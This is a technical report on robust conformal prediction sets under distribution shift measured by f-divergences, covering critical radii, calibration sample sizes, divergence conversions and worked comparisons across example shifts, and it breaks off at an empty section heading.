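Real inputs differ in difficulty, but the same threshold applies to all of them. Suppose that in 1% of calibration examples a model gives the true label a probability of 0.0001 or less. These examples have scores of at least 9.2, so any level above 99% puts the threshold at 9.2 or higher. All the scores in the ten-class table are lower than that, so both kinds of input would receive all ten labels, even if the model is right about the other 99% of examples. With a 90% target, the level passes 99% once the KL radius exceeds 0.144.

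Wrong labels in the calibration data have a similar effect. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) considers labels of which a share ε is replaced at random, with all K classes equally likely. A set with average size m contains such a random label with probability m/K. If the set covers correct labels with probability C, its coverage on the noisy data is (1 − ε)C + εm/K. Since C is at most 1, reaching the level β requires

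m/K ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/ε.

For ε = 1% and a 90% target, this bound does not constrain the standard set or the robust set at a KL radius of 0.1. At a radius of 0.5, the average set must contain at least 97.4% of the classes, or 974 out of 1,000. This holds for any model or score when calibration uses the noisy labels uncorrected. If ε is known, the paper's method subtracts the random part to estimate C and calibrates on that estimate.

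### The choice of score

Apart from rounding error, replacing −log p with 1 − p does not change the sets, because both scores put all examples in the same order. Huang and colleagues state the general rule, which goes back to Vovk and colleagues. At very high coverage levels, −log p is safer because in single-precision arithmetic 1 − p rounds to exactly 1 when p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and a threshold of 1 admits every label.

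If the probabilities are correct, this ordering gives the smallest average set at any coverage level. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) credit this result to Sadinle and colleagues in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*. A robust threshold, however, depends on very small probabilities being accurate, and these are the hardest to check.

A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), scores a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that one, with the aim of more even coverage across easy and hard inputs. Unlikely labels all score just below 1, and so do confident mistakes. In a worked example in the tutorial *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2022), the threshold is already 0.999995 at a level of 90%. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the long tail of small probabilities using an Inception network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000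 classes. APS sets averaged 88 labels at 90% coverage, and 6.3 when they replaced the probabilities with ranks.

They also found that raising the coverage level from 90% to 95% on ImageNet increased the average APS set from 21 labels to 45. With regularized APS (RAPS), which penalizes low-ranked labels, the average went from 3.3 to 8.6. With their own score, which keeps only the largest probability and the rank, it went from 3.0 to 7.6. A KL radius of 0.021 raises the required level from 90% to 95%, so protecting against a shift that small more than doubles the average set size with all three scores.

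Few benchmarks go much beyond 95% coverage. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (Boman, 2026) is an exception, averaging set size over error rates from 0.1% up to the model's own error rate. For a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average was 6.7 labels for APS without its usual random term and 5.6 for a score based on the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label. It was 2.8 for a score based on the distance, in the network's internal features, to the average calibration example of the class. A score that does not rely on the output probabilities can therefore make sets much smaller at strict levels. Boman notes, however, that all conformal predictors return nearly every class as the error rate approaches zero.

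Some scores make the set grow in larger steps. Wang and colleagues designed theirs to produce as many single-label sets as possible. In their ten-class illustration, the labels ranked second to seventh share one score, so the set grows from one label to seven when the threshold reaches that score. A slightly larger radius could cause that jump.

A method's advantage in set size can also shrink as the coverage level rises. *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (2025) compares methods for ordered classes on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs. Its main method produced sets that were smaller than the best competitor's by 40% at the 90% level, 36% at 95% and 25% at 99%.

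## When the robust set becomes the whole label space

A robust set can equal the whole label space for three reasons. The divergence may raise the required level β to 1. The calibration sample may be too small for the level that the radius requires, which makes the threshold infinite. Or the threshold may be finite but higher than the score of every class. More calibration data helps only in the second case, and a better model helps only when the threshold is finite.

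### Divergences that reach level 1 at a finite radius

Let β approach 1 in the equation for β. The covered outcomes then contribute f(1 − α) to the radius. The misses contribute α · f(M)/M, and M = α/(1 − β) grows without bound, so their contribution tends to α times the limit of f(t)/t for large t. The required level therefore reaches 1 at the radius

ρ* = f(1 − α) + α · lim f(t)/t.

If f grows no faster than linearly, the limit is finite and so is ρ*. For total variation, both terms are α/2, so ρ* = α. For reverse KL, the limit is zero, so ρ* = −log(1 − α). For squared Hellinger, the terms are ½(1 − √(1 − α))² and α/2, so ρ* = 1 − √(1 − α).

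| Divergence | Limit of f(t)/t | Critical radius ρ* | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1/2 | α | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | −log(1 − α) | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.0101 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/2 | 1 − √(1 − α) | 0.051 | 0.025 | 0.0050 |
| Power divergence, k = 0.9 | 10 | (1 − (1 − α)^0.9)/0.09 | 1.005 | 0.501 | 0.100 |
| KL, chi-squared | infinite | none | – | – | – |

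The power divergences, indexed by k, form a family that links the divergences in the rows. For k between 0 and 1, the critical radius is (1 − (1 − α)^k)/(k(1 − k)), which is close to α/(1 − k) when k is near 1. At a 90% coverage target (α = 0.1), the critical radius is 1.0 for k = 0.9 and 10 for k = 0.99. It grows without bound as k approaches 1, where the power divergence becomes the KL divergence.

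Suppose that a share ε of future cases is of a kind that the calibration distribution P never produces, and that the rest follow P. The scores of the new cases could exceed any finite threshold. This mixture has a total variation distance of ε from P, a reverse KL divergence of −log(1 − ε) and a squared Hellinger divergence of 1 − √(1 − ε). When ε = α, these equal the critical radii ρ* in the table. For example, if a tenth of future cases may be entirely new, no finite threshold can guarantee more than 90% coverage.

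The KL and chi-squared divergences of the same mixture are infinite for every positive ε, so no KL or chi-squared ball of finite radius contains it. The lack of a critical radius under KL therefore doesn't help a user who expects new kinds of cases. A KL-robust set may still cover these cases if their scores are ordinary, since coverage depends only on the scores, but the KL ball around the data distribution gives no reason to expect this.

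In their first preprint, Cauchois and colleagues assume that f grows superlinearly, meaning that f(t)/t grows without bound. They need this to ensure that a set with coverage 1 before the shift keeps coverage 1 after it. They also need it to ensure that any Q at a finite divergence from P is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so Q gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under P.

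*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) applies the robust quantile to decisions under random constraints. It requires f only to be convex and finite for positive t, and it assumes absolute continuity separately. That assumption excludes entirely new scores, but it does not remove the critical radius. If the scores have a continuous distribution, an absolutely continuous Q can put a share α of its probability on the rare scores above any given threshold while keeping its divergence from P below ρ*. The exception is a threshold at the upper limit of the scores under P, if they have one, but that limit cannot be determined from a sample.

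The condition in Ai and Ren's coverage theorem gives the same boundary. The theorem guarantees full coverage of 1 − α when g(1) ≥ 1 − α, where g(β) is the lowest coverage, under any shift in the ball, of a set with coverage β on the calibration distribution. When f grows superlinearly, g(1) is 1 and the condition holds at every radius. When f grows linearly, g(1) is 1 − ρ for total variation, e^(−ρ) for reverse KL and (1 − ρ)² for squared Hellinger, and in each case the condition is equivalent to ρ ≤ ρ*.

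When the condition fails, the theorem guarantees only g(1) coverage, but the actual set always contains the true label. The required level is then 1, and the quantile at level 1 is the added infinite score, so the set is the whole label space.

Some distances have two parts, only one of which has a critical radius. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball, for example, lets every score move by up to ε and also lets a share ρ of the probability move anywhere. *When Environments Shift* restates a threshold for this ball from work by Aolaritei and colleagues, which adds ε to the score quantile and raises the quantile's level by about ρ. Solving for the ρ at which the level passes 1 gives ρ = α − 2/(n + 1), almost the same as for total variation. The local part ε can make the set very large but never infinite.

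### The limit from the calibration sample

Under KL and chi-squared, β stays below 1 at every finite radius, yet the threshold can still be infinite, as it often was when Ai and Ren simulated the method of Cauchois and colleagues. *Conformal-DRO* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to build uncertainty sets for optimization, includes this case in its statement of the split conformal rule. At level β, the threshold is infinite when (n + 1)β rounds up to n + 1, which happens once

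(n + 1)(1 − β) < 1.

The permitted miss rate is then below 1/(n + 1), the rate at which new scores exceed the largest calibration score, so even that score is too low a threshold.

Putting β = n/(n + 1) into the equation for β gives the critical radius for n calibration examples:

ρₙ = (n/(n + 1)) · f((1 − α)(n + 1)/n) + f(α(n + 1))/(n + 1).

The exact set has a finite threshold up to ρₙ and is trivial beyond it, provided that n + 1 is at least 1/α. With fewer examples, even the standard set is trivial. For the main shift models the formula becomes:

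- KL: log(n + 1) − (1 − α) log n − H(α), with H(α) the entropy of a coin with bias α.
- Chi-squared: (α(n + 1) − 1)²/(2n).
- Total variation: α − 1/(n + 1).
- Bounded likelihood ratio: Γ = α(n + 1).

| Critical radius, 90% target | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | No limit on n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.145 | 0.367 | 0.596 | 0.826 | none |
| Chi-squared | 0.414 | 4.91 | 49.9 | 500 | none |
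| Total variation | 0.0901 | 0.0990 | 0.0999 | 0.09999 | 0.1 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0716 | 0.0997 | 0.1046 | 0.1053 | 0.1054 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0246 | 0.0418 | 0.0482 | 0.0503 | 0.0513 |
| Bounded ratio Γ | 10.1 | 100.1 | 1,000.1 | 10,000.1 | none |

For large n, the critical radius under KL is about α log n − H(α), so ten times as much data adds only α log 10, or 0.23 at a 90% target. The chi-squared radius is roughly α²n/2, so it grows in proportion to the sample size. Under total variation and reverse KL, the radius is within about 5% of its upper limit at 1,000 examples, and more data barely increases it. The squared Hellinger radius approaches its limit more slowly and is still 19% below it at 1,000 examples.

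The same calculation in reverse gives the smallest calibration sample for which the exact threshold is finite.

| Ball | Target | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 90% | 15 | 60 | 3,821 | about 569,000 |
| Chi-squared | 90% | 15 | 36 | 118 | 218 |
| KL | 95% | 40 | 372 | about 1.2 million | about 26 billion |
| Chi-squared | 95% | 36 | 115 | 438 | 838 |

Few labelled datasets could support a KL radius of 1 at a 90% target, and none could at 95%. The critical radius also shrinks as the target rises. With 1,000 calibration examples, the critical KL radius falls from 0.367 at a 90% target to 0.148 at 95% and 0.014 at 99%. The critical chi-squared radius falls from 4.9 to 1.2 and 0.041. At 99.9%, the standard set already uses the largest score as its threshold, and the critical radius is practically zero.

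A finite threshold is also only a minimum requirement. At the critical radius, the threshold depends on a single score, the largest, so one more bad prediction in the sample can greatly change the interval.

Reweighting makes the limit depend on the input. In Ai and Ren's method, the added infinite score gets the weight w(x) of the new input, which is larger the more common that input has become since calibration. The interval for x is infinite if w(x) makes up more than 1 − β of the total weight, including w(x) itself. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples with an average weight of 1. An input with weight 1 then has the critical KL radius of 0.367 from the table. For an input with weight 10, the infinite score has 10/1,010 of the total weight, the same share as in an unweighted sample of 100, so the critical radius is 0.145. As the radius grows, inputs that have become much more common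 get infinite intervals first.

Synthetic calibration data can relax the limit but takes more computing time. In *When Environments Shift*, a generative model produces the calibration scores while the vehicle drives, and 500 to 1,000 scores per planning step keep the total computation under half a second. With a KL ball and a 90% target, that many scores would allow radii of 0.30 to 0.37. The planner in the simulations avoids this limit because it uses a Wasserstein distance, which adds a margin to the threshold instead of raising the coverage level. Synthetic scores also introduce error, because the radius has to cover the gap between the generative model and reality.

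### Finite sets that no longer carry the guarantee

The basic construction of Cauchois and colleagues, a plug-in estimate of the worst-case quantile, never returns an infinite threshold. The threshold is the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is nβ rounded up, which is at most n. Once β exceeds (n − 1)/n, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and increasing the radius further doesn't change it.

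The theorem bounds coverage from below by g(k/(n + 1)), where k is the threshold's position among the sorted calibration scores and g depends on the true divergence. On average over calibration samples, the threshold covers k/(n + 1) of the calibration distribution. Since g is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of g applied to this coverage is at least g(k/(n + 1)).

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target under KL, the plug-in threshold reaches the largest calibration score at a radius of about 0.367. Larger radii give the same set, so the guaranteed coverage over the ball falls to 87% at a radius of 0.5, 84% at 0.65, 78% at 1 and 61% at 2. The version with an added infinite score keeps the 90% guarantee at all four radii, but only by returning the whole label space, which gives no information about the label.

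A method can therefore return a finite set without delivering the requested protection. If (n + 1)(1 − β) is below 1, which can be checked without data, a finite plug-in set has the 90% guarantee only up to ρₙ. For example, an evaluation that reports finite intervals at a KL radius of 0.65 with 1,000 calibration examples has a proven guarantee only up to a radius of 0.367. The intervals may still reach 90% coverage in the experiment, since the test distribution need not be the least favourable one.

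The corrected set of Cauchois and colleagues has the same limit. Its raised level, (1 + 1/n)β, exceeds 1 exactly when β exceeds n/(n + 1). The formula is then undefined, because g takes arguments only up to 1. *When Environments Shift* repeats the formula without a minimum sample size. Code that caps the level at 1 returns the largest score, so it produces the plug-in set without warning that the correction has stopped working.

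### How tight the sample limit is

The 84% figure at a radius of 0.65 is a lower bound, and the true worst case is milder, because the bound allows a different least favourable shift for each calibration sample. A real shift does not depend on which examples were in the sample.

When the threshold is the largest of n calibration scores, its worst-case average coverage can be computed exactly. Let v be the share of the calibration distribution with scores below that of a test example. The threshold misses this example if all n calibration scores are lower, which has probability vⁿ. The average miss rate under Q is the Q-average of vⁿ. Among all Q in a KL ball, the one that maximizes this average has a likelihood ratio proportional to exp(λvⁿ), with λ set by the radius. For n = 1,000 and a radius of 0.65, the maximum is 11.7%, so average coverage is at least 88.3%, which is still short of 90%.

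The same calculation shows that using the largest of 1,000 scores as the threshold keeps average coverage at 90% or more up to a KL radius of about 0.53 and a chi-squared radius of about 9.8. The exact rule switches to the whole label space at smaller radii than necessary, 0.367 for KL and 4.9 for chi-squared. Under total variation the two limits agree, because moving probability to the highest scores uses no more of the radius than moving it elsewhere.

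This slack exists only on average over calibration samples. For a given sample, Cauchois and colleagues prove that coverage under shift is at least g evaluated at the threshold's true coverage on the calibration distribution, and the least favourable shift attains this bound. In about one sample in twenty, a new score has more than a 0.3% chance of exceeding the largest of 1,000 calibration scores, three times the average. For those samples, some shift within a KL radius of 0.367 lowers coverage below about 87%, even though the exact rule still returns a finite set. A user with only one calibration sample therefore has good reason to leave the slack unused.

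### When the labels run out

In classification, the prediction set for an input x contains every class once the threshold reaches the highest score among x's labels. This can happen even when β is well below 1 and the calibration sample is large. The radius at which it happens varies by input and depends on the model.

In the ten-class example with an accurate and a weak model, every input has the same ten probabilities, so each model's prediction sets all grow to the whole label space at the same radius. The weak model's set contains all ten labels once β exceeds 99.5%. With unlimited calibration data, this happens at a KL radius of 0.21 or a chi-squared radius of 0.91. For the accurate model, the threshold is 99.98%, reached at a KL radius of 0.53 or a chi-squared radius of 25.

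With 1,000 calibration examples, the accurate model's exact set becomes trivial at a KL radius of 0.367 instead, because the required rank then exceeds the number of calibration scores. Just below that radius, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the set holds all ten labels in 18% of calibration samples. Just above it, the exact set holds all ten in every sample, while the plug-in set still does so in only 18%. The weak model's set usually holds all ten labels before the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and its exact and plug-in sets differ much less.

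The prediction set becomes the whole label space much sooner for inputs that the model cannot classify at all. If the model gives each of K classes the probability 1/K, every label has the score log K, so the set contains either all labels or none. It contains all of them once the permitted miss rate 1 − β falls below the share of calibration examples whose true label received a probability of 1/K or less.

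Suppose a few such inputs appear in the accurate model's data, too few to affect the threshold. With ten classes, their labels all score 2.30, which is above the standard threshold of 0.09, so their standard sets are empty. Once β exceeds 91%, the threshold jumps to 3.00 and they receive all ten labels. A KL or chi-squared radius of 0.0006 is enough to cause this, while ordinary inputs go from one label to two. A small share of trivial sets in a robust classifier's output may therefore reflect a few inputs that the model could never have classified, rather than the size of the radius.

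Ambiguity in the data sets a lower bound on set size that no score or model can get around. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), a paper on uneven coverage across groups, gives such a bound and credits the argument to Correia and colleagues. It starts from the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the label, in nats, that remains when the input is known. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how rarely a small set can miss an uncertain label. For a robust set, the miss rate in the bound is 1 − β, and the mean size on the calibration distribution is at least

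exp( H(Y|X) − H(1 − β) − (1 − β) log(K − 1) ),

if 1 − β is below one half and each empty set counts as one label. The H with a single argument is again the entropy of a coin. As β approaches 1, the last two terms vanish and the bound rises to exp(H(Y|X)).

If the labels are pure noise, H(Y|X) is log K and the bound approaches K, so strong robustness makes the sets nearly trivial for every model. With ten equally likely classes and a KL radius of 0.1, the average set must contain at least 8.9 labels. The bound is much weaker for less ambiguous data. In the weak model's example, the bound is 5.3 labels at the same radius, while the actual set has nine, and the bound never exceeds 6.0. The remaining labels enter the set because each is occasionally the true one, but such rare events add little to the entropy.

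If a class cannot occur for a given input, leaving it out never reduces coverage, so an ideal set could stay small at every coverage level. With the score −log p, the set excludes such a class at every threshold only if the model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Standard classifiers give every class a positive probability, apart from rounding, so the set includes even impossible classes once the threshold is high enough.

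A regression outcome with a known range behaves similarly. If exam marks run from 0 to 100 and the score is |y − μ(x)|, the interval can be cut off at 0 and 100, so its mean length never exceeds 100, even if the threshold is infinite. The interval covers every possible mark once the threshold reaches 50 for a student with a predicted mark of 50, but only once it reaches 90 for a student with a predicted mark of 90.

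## The same shift measured by different divergences

Equal radii in two divergences do not describe equal shifts. A fair comparison therefore takes one shift, measures it with each divergence, and uses each result as the radius for that divergence. The shifted distribution then lies on the boundary of every ball, so every set keeps its coverage under that shift. The sets differ in size only because the balls also contain other distributions. The levels, half-widths and sample sizes below were calculated for this report from the equation for β, with a 90% target unless stated otherwise.

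### Losing half of the population

Suppose a hospital calibrates a predictor on the patients of two equally large clinics, and one clinic then closes. The likelihood ratio is 2 for patients of the open clinic and 0 for patients of the closed one. Averaging f over the two halves gives a KL divergence of log 2, a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 and a total variation of 0.5. No event becomes more than twice as likely, so Γ is 2.

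| Shift model | Size of this shift | Level β | Half-width, Gaussian residuals | Calibration points for a finite exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift (standard set) | – | 0.90 | 1.64 | 9 |
| Bounded likelihood ratio | Γ = 2 | 0.95 | 1.96 | 19 |
| Chi-squared | 0.5 | 0.9915 | 2.63 | 118 |
| KL | 0.693 | 0.99996 | 4.12 | about 26,400 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.293 | 1 | infinite | never |
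| Total variation | 0.5 | 1 | infinite | never |

Closing one clinic at most doubles the miss rate, which happens when every miss was at the clinic that stays open. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% after the closure, a predictor must therefore miss at most 5% before it. So 95% is the lowest level that is enough wherever the misses fall. The bounded-ratio model gives exactly this level. The other models go above it because they also cover distributions unrelated to the closure.

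The chi-squared ball of radius 0.5 also contains a distribution that makes an event of probability 0.85% almost twelve times as likely and everything else about 9% less likely. The KL ball contains one that raises an event's probability from 1 in 26,400 to 1 in 10. The total variation ball contains one in which half of all future cases are of an entirely new kind. These distributions all fit within the balls because a divergence is an average, and a very large change in probability for a very small group can produce the same average as the closure's moderate change for everyone.

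The gap depends on how much of the population remains. If the remaining subgroup made up a share r of the original population, the shift has Γ = 1/r, a chi-squared divergence of (1/r − 1)/2, a KL divergence of log(1/r) and a total variation of 1 − r.

| Share r of the remaining subgroup | Bounded ratio | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.910 | 0.963 | 0.984 | trivial |
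| 50% | 0.950 | 0.9915 | 0.99996 | trivial |
| 10% | 0.990 | 0.9989 | 1 − 3.9×10⁻¹² | trivial |

If a share r of the patients remains after the shift, the permitted miss rate is αr under the bounded ratio and close to α²r under chi-squared when r is small. Under KL it is roughly proportional to r^(1/α), which is r^10 for a 90% target. Total variation gives a trivial set once the share of patients lost reaches α, or a tenth for the same target.

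Cauchois and colleagues avoid this problem when they estimate a radius from data. They look for large subgroups of inputs with poor coverage, raise the threshold until coverage there reaches the target, and only then calculate the radius that corresponds to that threshold. If a level of 95% is enough, the radius is 0.021 in KL or 0.026 in chi-squared, far below the closure's 0.693 and 0.5. The threshold is the same for every f, so the choice of divergence affects only which additional shifts the guarantee covers.

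### Many small changes that do not affect the scores

Suppose a regression has 50 independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. The residuals don't depend on the features, so the distribution of the scores doesn't change, and the standard set still covers 90% without any adjustment for the shift.

Each feature contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the KL divergence. Because the features are independent, these contributions add up to 0.25 nats. For chi-squared, the quantity 1 + 2ρ multiplies across features, so the total is (e^0.5 − 1)/2 = 0.324. The total variation is 0.276. Setting the radius to these values requires a level of 99.7% under KL and 98.8% under chi-squared. With Gaussian residuals, the half-width rises from 1.64 to 2.94 under KL and to 2.51 under chi-squared. Total variation gives a trivial set. The bounded-ratio model does too,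 because the ratio of two normal densities with different means has no upper limit.

The waste increases with the number of features, even though each one moves by the same small amount.

| Features that move | KL radius | KL level | Chi-squared radius | Chi-squared level | Total variation radius | Total variation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.927 | 0.005 | 0.926 | 0.040 | 0.940 |
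| 10 | 0.05 | 0.969 | 0.053 | 0.962 | 0.126 | trivial |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.9967 | 0.324 | 0.988 | 0.276 | trivial |
| 200 | 1 | 0.999998 | 3.19 | 0.9985 | 0.520 | trivial |

With seven shifted features, the total variation set is already trivial. Under KL, once the radius is large, each additional feature reduces the permitted miss rate by about 5%. Under chi-squared, the reduction approaches 1% per feature. The permitted miss rate therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of shifted features under both KL and chi-squared.

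### Data, scores and misses

The data processing inequality explains the waste. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) interprets it as meaning that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. When a score function maps many examples to the same score, the likelihood ratio of that score is the average of the examples' likelihood ratios, weighted by their probability under P. Since f is convex, f of this average is at most the average of f over the individual ratios, so the divergence between the score distributions is at most the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels.

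In the hospital example, suppose the patients of both clinics have the same distribution of scores. The ratios of 2 and 0 then average to 1 at every score, so the score divergence is zero. The KL divergence of the closure on the full data is still 0.693.

The same argument applies to the step from scores to misses. Only the divergence between the two miss rates matters for coverage, so a radius measured on scores or on full data is safe but can be much larger than needed.

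By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the joint distribution equals the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the label given the input. Ai and Ren add these two terms to set a radius for the method of Cauchois and colleagues. In one setting of their simulation, two of 50 features shift by half a standard deviation, which contributes the same 0.25 nats as the 50 small changes above. Ai and Ren's own method reweights for the shift in the inputs, so it needs a radius only for the shift in the labels given the inputs.

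Part of the excess would remain even if the user knew the shift of the features exactly, because the user still might not know where the misses are. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the worst place for them is where the likelihood ratio is highest. For the 50 features, this region has a probability of 2.3% before the shift and 10% after it, so a level of 97.7% would protect any model and any score against this one shift. The rise from 90% to 97.7% accounts for not knowing where the misses are, and the further rise to 98.8% or 99.7% accounts for the other distributions in the ball.

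### Measuring the radius on scores

Measuring the divergence between score distributions removes much of the unnecessary size of the prediction sets. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use robust conformal prediction to check whether a running system will meet its safety requirements. Their theory assumes a bound on the divergence between distributions of whole trajectories, but in the experiments they estimate the total variation between score distributions.

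One of their examples is a simulated F-16 aircraft that must stay above 60 feet. The height has independent random noise at each time step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. For a coverage target of 80%, their radius of 0.142 requires a level of 94.2%. In 50 repetitions with 2,000 calibration trajectories each, their direct method reached 80% coverage with this correction and fell short without it.

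A radius measured on the trajectories would have made the prediction set trivial. Over the 106 time steps that the requirement covers, the total variation between the two noise distributions is about 0.74, as calculated here, which is far above the allowed error rate of 0.2. For a single time step, the total variation is only 0.074.

A user can compare inputs before any outcome is known, but computing the score of the true label requires the outcome. The radius also depends on the score function and has to change with it. Zhao and colleagues fit smooth densities to the scores from both distributions and integrate the difference. They do this for three score functions and use the largest result for all three. A small test sample makes such an estimate uncertain.

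*When Environments Shift* also defines its radius on scores and describes how to choose it for conditions without test data. The method estimates the radius from pooled test scores from the most similar conditions already seen, such as similar traffic densities. This works only if the discrepancy changes gradually between conditions.

Even a correct score radius can make prediction sets unnecessarily large, because a divergence doesn't distinguish between scores that grow and scores that shrink. If a change halves all Gaussian residuals, the coverage of the standard set rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the KL divergence between the old and new scores is 0.318. Using that value as the radius raises the level to 99.8% and nearly doubles the width of the intervals, although narrower intervals would have kept coverage at 90%.

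### Converting one radius into another

Sometimes a user knows a bound in one divergence but wants to use another, perhaps because the available software supports only the second. An inequality between the two gives a valid radius for the new ball, but that ball must contain the old one, so the resulting prediction set is never smaller.

The best-known conversion uses Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2V², where V is the total variation. It turns a KL radius of ρ into a total variation radius of √(ρ/2), which reaches α when ρ is 2α² and makes the set trivial. For a 90% target, this happens at a KL radius of 0.02. Using the KL ball directly at that radius requires a level of only 94.9% and gives a Gaussian half-width of 1.95. For a 99% target, the conversion makes the set trivial from a KL radius of 0.0002, where a level of 99.2% would be enough.

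*Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013) points out that Pinsker's inequality is not sharp, but a better inequality would hardly help here. When an event's probability moves from 45% to 55%, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.0201, so the best possible conversion also gives a trivial set at a KL divergence of about 0.02. *Joint Range of f-divergences* (2010) proves that two-outcome distributions essentially determine which pairs of values two divergences can take. The equation for β also has only two outcomes, but it fixes the probability of a miss after the shift at α. A general conversion has to hold for events of any probability, including those near one half, where a given change in probability produces the least KL divergence. The resulting total variation ball also contains distributions that raise the miss rate from zero to 10%, which no KL ball contains.

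Converting chi-squared to KL loses less but still raises the level substantially. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio under Q, which is at most the logarithm of the average ratio. That average is 1 + 2ρ for a chi-squared divergence of ρ, so the KL radius is log(1 + 2ρ). For the clinic closure, this gives log 2, which is the true KL divergence, so no inequality could give a smaller radius. The level still rises from 99.15% to 99.996%, because the KL ball contains many more distributions. For the 50 features, the conversion gives 0.5, twice the true KL divergence, and a level of 99.97%.

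Other conversions need additional information. A total variation radius alone puts no limit on KL, because a small amount of probability can move to an event that was arbitrarily rare. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, study "reverse Pinsker inequalities", which bound KL from above. Such a bound is possible once the likelihood ratio is capped. With a total variation of at most 0.05 and a ratio of at most 2, the KL divergence is at most 0.05 × 2 log 2 = 0.069. For 90% coverage, using either limit directly requires a level of 95%, while the KL radius derived from both requires 97.6%.

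*A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) gives the range of an f-divergence when the likelihood ratio has known bounds. If the ratio lies between 0 and Γ, convexity makes the divergence largest when the ratio takes only those two values. This happens when the shift removes everyone outside a subgroup of share 1/Γ, as in the hospital example. A user who knows only that Γ is 2 and converts to KL must therefore use a radius of log 2 and the level of 99.996%.

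If the ratio must also be at least 1/2, the largest possible KL divergence falls from 0.693 to 0.231, and the required level falls to 99.6%. For chi-squared, the radius becomes 0.25 and the level 98.5%. Both levels are still well above the 95% required when the bound Γ = 2 is used directly. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) avoids converting the ratio bound to a divergence by building its conformal intervals on a bounded-ratio model of hidden confounding.

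*On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) shows that KL and reverse KL can take any pair of positive values, so the value of one cannot be converted into a bound on the other. The clinic closure has a KL divergence of 0.693 but an infinite reverse KL divergence, because half of the old population has disappeared.

### A shift that reverses the order

For the clinic closure, the bounded ratio required the lowest level, followed by chi-squared, KL and total variation. This order is reversed for a different shift, in which a sensor fault that used to affect one reading in a million now affects one in a hundred, while all other readings keep their relative frequencies.

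The total variation is 0.01, because 1% of the probability has moved. The KL divergence is 0.082, the chi-squared divergence is 50 and the ratio bound Γ is 10,000. The required level is 91% for total variation, which gives a half-width of 1.70 with Gaussian residuals. It rises to 97.9% for KL (half-width 2.32), 99.99% for chi-squared (3.89) and 99.999% for the bounded ratio (4.42). A finite threshold needs 11 calibration points under total variation and 99,999 under the bounded ratio.

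Total variation gives almost exactly the right bound here. Faulty readings make up 1% of cases, so coverage can't fall by more than about one percentage point, however badly the predictor does on them.

The next table compares the three shifts. The second column gives the level that would protect against the named shift alone, regardless of where the misses occur.

| Shift | This shift alone | Bounded ratio | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation |
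|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the population disappears | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.9915 | 0.99996 | trivial |
| 50 features move by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.977 | trivial | 0.988 | 0.9967 | trivial |
| A one-in-a-million fault becomes one in a hundred | 0.909 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.979 | 0.910 |

No divergence requires the lowest level in all three rows. The bounded ratio requires a low level when a shift changes many probabilities by similar factors, and total variation does when a small amount of probability moves a long way. Chi-squared requires a lower level than KL for the first two shifts but a higher one for the third, where the squared ratio of a very rare event dominates the average.

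Ai and Ren's objection to pointwise bounds also arises in studies of hidden confounding, where an unmeasured cause affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) describes a simple case in which the confounder is unbounded, so no finite Γ holds and the bounded-ratio analysis gives no informative range for the treatment effect. The paper bounds an f-divergence instead, and *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits an average squared ratio, much as chi-squared does. These arguments are sound for shifts like those in the second and third rows, but when a subgroup takes over the population, bounding the average gives larger prediction sets than a pointwise bound.

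A user who has valid bounds in several divergences can calculate the calibration level each bound requires and use the lowest, because each guarantee holds separately. If the hospital knows both that Γ is at most 2 and that the KL divergence is at most 0.693, it can calibrate at 95% and ignore the KL bound.

For some harmless shifts, every f-divergence is a poor measure. Suppose scores are recorded to two decimal places, and an equipment change then adds 0.005 to each. None of the new values occurred before, so the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which accounts for this shift by adding 0.005 to the threshold and leaving the level at 90%.

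## Simulations in which the shift is known

In a simulation the experimenter chooses both the calibration distribution and the test distribution, and so can calculate the divergence between them. The equation for β then predicts the size of the robust sets, and this prediction helps explain the results. The two most detailed studies of this kind date from 2020 and 2024. Only one of the newer simulations discussed below includes an f-divergence ball.

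### Five methods on one regression problem

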